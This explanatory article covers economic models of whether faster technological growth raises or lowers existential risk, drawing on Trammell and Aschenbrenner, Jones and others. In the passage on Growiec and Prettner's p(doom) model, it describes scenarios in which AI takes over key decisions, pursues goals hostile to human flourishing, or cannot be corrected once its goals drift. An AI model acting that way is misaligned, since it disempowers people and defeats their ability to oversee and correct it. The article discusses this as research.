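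If γ is below 1, no growth rate can give humanity a chance of surviving forever, but growth still affects how long humanity lasts. With γ at 0.5 and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's other values unchanged, the hazard settles at 0.5% a year, so the catastrophe comes after 200 years on average. A world that stayed at today's hazard of 0.1% a year would last 1,000 years on average. So if γ is in the 0.3 to 0.8 range that Lashkari derived, faster growth could bring extinction closer.

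### A ten-year leap

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. Technology advances by 2% a year, γ is 1.5 and the discount rate is 2%. The hazard reaches about 0.1% in 2024, peaks at nearly 0.2% about 25 years later, and then declines. The chance of long-run survival from 2024 onward is about 65%.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the parameters so that the hazard would peak at about that time and the curve would be easy to see, so the date is not a prediction. In their model, society makes no sacrifice for safety until the hazard peaks, which they concede is unappealing. A small change to the formula would let precautions begin earlier without changing the model's long-run results.

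In the long run, the hazard falls by only 0.4% a year, while the share of potential consumption that people keep falls by 1.2% and consumption still grows by 0.8%. More than 90% of the cumulative risk from 2024 onwards comes after the hazard peaks, so this time of perils lasts for centuries.

Now suppose that technology suddenly jumps ahead by ten years' worth of progress, or about 22%, and then continues to grow at 2%. The world skips ten years in which the hazard would have risen from 0.1% to 0.122%. Those years would have added

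$$0.001\int_0^{10} e^{0.02t}\,dt \approx 0.011$$

to cumulative risk. Removing them multiplies the chance of survival by *e*<sup>0.011</sup>, or about 1.011, which raises it from 65% to about 65.7%. This gain of 0.7 percentage points comes entirely from the skipped years, and it depends on policy moving forward along with technology.

People alive at the time of the leap would see the hazard jump from 0.1% to 0.122%. In their conference slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest there may be an "illusion of risky growth", in which a visible rise in danger hides an improvement in the long-run odds. They add that concern for the short term can still be a reason to slow technology down. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today might reasonably refuse the leap.

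As in the 2019 draft, a boom that is later reversed raises cumulative risk if it comes while the hazard is still rising. If it comes after the hazard has peaked, it lowers cumulative risk, because even temporary wealth then adds more to safety than to danger.

Both simulations start with the same hazard today, the same γ and the same discount rate, but the probability of long-run survival is 19% in one and 65% in the other. The absolute numbers therefore deserve little confidence. The direction of growth's effect on survival is better supported, but only within the models' assumptions.

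### Why stopping is fatal

If technology stops advancing forever while dangerous technologies exist, the technology level *A* stays fixed and the planner has no reason to keep tightening her policy. The hazard then stays constant, so a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask what would happen if a shock returned the world to its state in 1924. The hazard was perhaps much lower then, but humanity would have to go through the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the following century again. If such resets kept happening, a catastrophe would presumably happen eventually.

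Growth can also be too slow even if it never stops. Suppose technology improves by the same absolute amount each year, so that its percentage growth rate falls towards zero. With the illustrative values, the hazard then falls too slowly for humanity to have any chance of surviving forever. To give humanity that chance, technology would have to grow faster than the fifth power of time.

### The growth rate that minimises risk

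In the models of state risk, an acceleration never raises cumulative risk, however fast growth becomes. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner focus instead on the rate of technological growth that minimizes cumulative risk, and they conclude that it is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth both raises consumption and lowers cumulative risk.

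The best rate of technological development can be finite because developing technology may carry transition risk. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog post, Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain that faster growth increases transition risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. Society then has to balance that risk against the benefit of leaving risky states sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the best rate stays above zero as long as any state risk exists, but it could still be lower than the current rate. Their result is therefore evidence against permanent stagnation, but it doesn't show that the world should speed up.

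## When does faster growth raise the risk?

The argument that faster growth makes humanity safer rests on three assumptions: that the danger comes mostly from technologies that already exist, that protection improves along with everything else, and that governments do more for safety as people grow richer. If any of them fails badly enough, faster growth can make a catastrophe more likely.

### When discovery itself is dangerous

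At the start of *Life and Growth*, Jones describes a "Russian roulette" model, in which each generation decides whether to do research. If it does, consumption rises by a fraction ḡ with probability 1 − π, but with a small probability π the research causes a fatal disaster. If it does none, consumption stays the same and nobody is in danger. Research is worthwhile, to a close approximation, as long as

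$$\bar g > \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,c}.$$

The last term is the value of a period of life, measured in periods of consumption. Suppose a successful round of research raises consumption by 2%, and one round in a thousand ends in disaster. Research is then worth the risk until a period of life is worth about 20 periods of consumption. If γ is 2 and a period of life is worth four periods of consumption today, society should stop the research once consumption has grown a little more than fourfold. If γ is 1 or more, there is always some level of wealth at which society should stop. If γ is below 1, the value of life levels off relative to consumption, so research can remain worthwhile forever, and if the disaster is existential, it eventually happens.

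Reaching the stopping point in the example takes about 73 rounds, and humanity has a 93% chance of surviving them. Because all the danger is transition risk, stopping earlier would improve that chance, but taking the rounds more slowly would not.

### How much risk would AI justify?

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, applied similar reasoning to artificial intelligence. In his simpler model, AI raises growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year people use it. He stresses that he made up the risk figures. In this model, people should keep using AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. He estimates that a year of life is worth six years of consumption today.

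With γ at 1, people should use AI for 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold in that time, and humanity runs a one-in-three risk of extinction. With γ at 2, they should use it for only four and a half years, and the risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio is five. This is below six from the start, so people should not use AI at all.

His second model treats the decision as a single gamble. If AI does not kill everyone at once, growth rises permanently from 2% to 10% or, in the most extreme case, consumption immediately becomes infinite. AI may also halve the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would double life expectancy to 200 years. The table gives the largest risk of extinction that a planner would accept.

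| Curvature γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2, the average American in this model already has six sevenths of the highest possible welfare, so even infinite consumption would add little. Longer lives have no such limit, because each extra year adds a full year of welfare. The figures are approximate. In July 2025 slides on the published version of the paper, Jones puts the cutoff for a γ of 2 or 3 at 2% or less, and at about 25% if AI halves mortality.

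Greater concern for future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk. Jones reduced the discount rate until welfare in the distant future counted almost as much as welfare today. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk fell from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI did not lengthen lives, but rose from 30% to 91% if it did. The second result depends on counting a larger population as a benefit, since fewer deaths with the same birth rate mean permanently faster population growth. In another example, where Jones held the number of births fixed, doubling life expectancy justified a risk of at most 50%.

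All these cutoffs measure how much danger a planner would accept, not whether growth improves the odds of survival. Jones assumes that a world without AI faces no existential risk, so in his models adopting AI can only worsen those odds. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reject that assumption.

Jones also assumes that the gamble is over as soon as people have taken it. In the 2026 revision of *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner argue that the catastrophe could come later. They consider four probabilities: that AI able to do every economically valuable task better than people arrives (*p*<sub>1</sub>), that it takes over the most important decisions (*p*<sub>2</sub>), that its goals conflict with human flourishing (*p*<sub>3</sub>), and that, if its goals are good at first, nobody can correct them when they later go wrong (*p*<sub>4</sub>). The chance of extinction or permanent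 disempowerment is

$$p_1p_2p_3 + p_1p_2(1-p_3)p_4.$$

If each probability is one half, the total is about 19%, and a third of it comes from the delayed route. Growiec and Prettner offer such numbers only as illustrations, since there is no historical data to estimate them from. They conclude that, for realistic values of γ, a planner would pay a great deal to remove even a small risk of extinction, and might refuse to develop such AI if some of the risk could not be removed.

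Their scenarios also challenge the idea that wealth leads to safety. They expect explosive growth only if AI takes over, because human decision-making would otherwise hold the economy back. But people who became rich this way would no longer control safety policy, so their greater willingness to pay for protection might not reduce the hazard.

### When haste adds to the danger

In the Russian roulette model, each advance is equally risky no matter how soon it follows the last. In reality, faster research might be more dangerous, for instance if laboratories had less time to learn from one accident before running the next experiment. In the 2011 version of *Life and Growth*, Jones compared society's choice to one between driving slowly and safely or fast and recklessly. If the death rate rises more than proportionally with growth and γ is above 1, the best policy in that version is to keep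 slowing growth without ever stopping it.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner examined the effect of haste in 2024 by adding the speed of technological progress, *Ȧ*, to their hazard formula:

$$\delta = k\,A^{a}\,\dot A^{\zeta}\,x^{b}.$$

The exponent ζ measures how strongly the yearly hazard responds to the speed of technological progress. If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly hazard but halves the years spent crossing a given range of technology, so cumulative risk stays the same. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the yearly hazard, so cumulative risk over that range doubles. Without a policy response, an acceleration therefore raises cumulative risk whenever ζ is above 1.

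A planner who already restricts consumption for the sake of safety will restrict it further when progress speeds up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that a brief acceleration then raises cumulative risk only if

$$\zeta > 1 + \frac{b}{\gamma-1}.$$

With *b* at 2 and γ at 1.5, the threshold is 5. It is so high because the planner cuts consumption when the speed rises. If ζ is 2 again and the speed doubles, the planner cuts consumption by 43%, and the yearly hazard rises by 32% instead of quadrupling. Because the world crosses the dangerous range in half the time, the risk from that range falls by about a third.

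Few governments would sacrifice that much consumption. It is proportionally more than ten times what Americans gave up in response to Covid-19. A higher γ makes the planner less willing to make this sacrifice, because each further cut in consumption hurts more. When γ is 2, the threshold falls to 3.

The formula also understates the cost of protecting society against many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new pathogens costs the same however many laboratories are operating, but every laboratory needs its own safety equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge this, and conclude only that policy can make acceleration safer than it would otherwise be. The higher threshold also applies only once precautions have begun, which in their main simulation doesn't happen until about 2049. Until then, the threshold is 1.

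### The safest rate of growth

The world probably faces danger from both existing technologies and new discoveries. As an illustration, suppose existing technologies create a hazard of 0.1% a year until technology has doubled, when the danger ends. New discoveries add a hazard of *qg*², where *g* is the growth rate of technology and *q* is a constant, and policy does not respond. Technology takes (ln 2)/*g* years to double, so cumulative risk on the way is

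$$X = \ln 2\left(\frac{0.001}{g} + q\,g\right).$$

Faster growth reduces the first term and increases the second. Their sum is smallest when the two hazards are equal. If discoveries also add 0.1% a year when growth is 2%, then *q* is 2.5, and 2% is the safest rate:

| Growth rate | Years to double | Risk from existing technology | Risk from discoveries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 139 | 0.139 | 0.009 | 0.147 |
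| 1% | 69 | 0.069 | 0.017 | 0.087 |
| 2% | 35 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.069 |
| 4% | 17 | 0.017 | 0.069 | 0.087 |
| 8% | 9 | 0.009 | 0.139 | 0.147 |

If discoveries were four times as dangerous, adding 0.4% risk a year at 2% growth, the safest growth rate would be 1%. If they added only 0.025% a year at 2% growth, the safest rate would be 4%.

Much of the disagreement about speed may be about which of the two hazards is larger. People who worry mainly about nuclear arsenals have reason to want technology to move past the present stage quickly, while those who worry mainly about the first attempts to build superhuman AI have reason to want those attempts to go slowly. Nobody has measured either hazard, so nobody can say whether current growth is above or below the safest rate.

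### When protection lags behind

A general acceleration in growth might not speed up some kinds of protection. Treaties, habits of caution and competent regulators may take decades to develop, however fast laboratories work. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protection depends only on the passage of time, and faster growth reduces a good chance of survival to zero.

To put numbers on it, measure time *t* in centuries from now, and suppose the hazard per century is 0.1 × *A*/(1 + *t*)². It starts at 0.1 per century, or about 0.1% a year. Technology pushes it up, while the passage of time brings it down. If technology grows as (1 + *t*)<sup>0.5</sup>, cumulative risk is

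$$0.1\int_0^\infty (1+t)^{-1.5}\,dt = 0.2,$$

and the chance of surviving forever is about 82%. If technology grows as (1 + *t*)<sup>1.5</sup>, the exponent inside the integral becomes −0.5. The sum is then infinite, so a catastrophe is certain.

People in the faster-growing world might not notice anything wrong, because their world also becomes safer over time. After a century, its hazard has fallen by about 29%, compared with 65% in the slower-growing world. But the hazard keeps falling so slowly that the faster-growing world has only a 16% chance of lasting 10,000 years, compared with 84% for the slower-growing one.

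If better protection made the hazard shrink with the cube of 1 + *t* instead of the square, the faster-growing world would again have an 82% chance of surviving forever. Slowing technology back down would also restore that chance, but people would lose the extra consumption. This is the reasoning behind differential technological development, the proposal to speed up protective technologies and hold back dangerous ones. Jones makes the related point that it may be best to delay AI while safety research lowers the risk, and to go ahead once waiting no longer helps.

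Trammell and Aschenbrenner present their example as one extreme. The other extreme is their planner, who adjusts protection as technology advances. Real protection probably lies between the two. A rich country can quickly pay for more wastewater monitoring, but experience with a new technology takes years to build up, however rich the country is.

### When governments do not respond

In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft, the researcher Carl Shulman doubted that governments would use rising wealth to improve safety. He argued that states could already combine high consumption with very low existential risk if they could coordinate and understood the risks. Without coordination, they may keep spending on war and dangerous technology however rich they become, for fear of falling behind and being conquered.

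His objection is serious because fear of conquest may not fade as people grow richer. A defeat in war can take people's lives and freedom, so protection from a rival remains valuable at any level of consumption, as longer lives do in Jones's calculations. A state also suffers all the harm from falling behind, whereas it shares the harm from a global catastrophe with everyone else.

AI companies face similar incentives. Growiec and Prettner expect competition to push firms to hand decisions to AI even when the firms would prefer to keep some control. They also doubt that one country's restraint would work unless its rivals joined in. Jones ended his 2025 slides by asking how to make AI companies take account of the risks they impose on others, and whether to tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

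Shulman and Thornley's case for more spending implies that governments already spend much less on precautions than the planner would, even at a conventional discount rate. But consistent underspending would not by itself make growth raise the risk. If governments always gave survival a tenth of the weight it deserves, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustrative values for state risk imply that the hazard would be about six times as high at each level of technology once precautions began. It would still fall by 0.4% a year in the long run.

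Government neglect that starts small but grows can do more damage in the long run than neglect that is large but constant. With the same parameter values, if the weight governments gave to survival shrank by 0.5% a year, halving about every 140 years, the hazard would stop falling and a catastrophe would eventually be certain.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that slowing technology lowers cumulative risk only if the policy failure is "severe and lasting enough" to outweigh the benefit of reaching a richer and more cautious future sooner. They accept that this could happen and call for research into what distorts the regulation of risky technologies. The likelihood of such a failure depends largely on whether rivalry between states eases as they grow richer, which the model does not address.

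They also don't see their result as an argument against regulation, because growth in their model makes the world safer largely by bringing strict regulation sooner. They describe the investor Marc Andreessen's 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* as a reaction against heavy AI regulation. Readers might take it to mean that society should never give up much consumption for safety, but they say their paper doesn't support that view. A government could welcome faster growth in general and still forbid the use of a particular technology. *Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 3*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, points out that a civilisation can know how to build nuclear weapons and never build any. For that to last, though, every state with the knowledge would have to trust the others not to use it.
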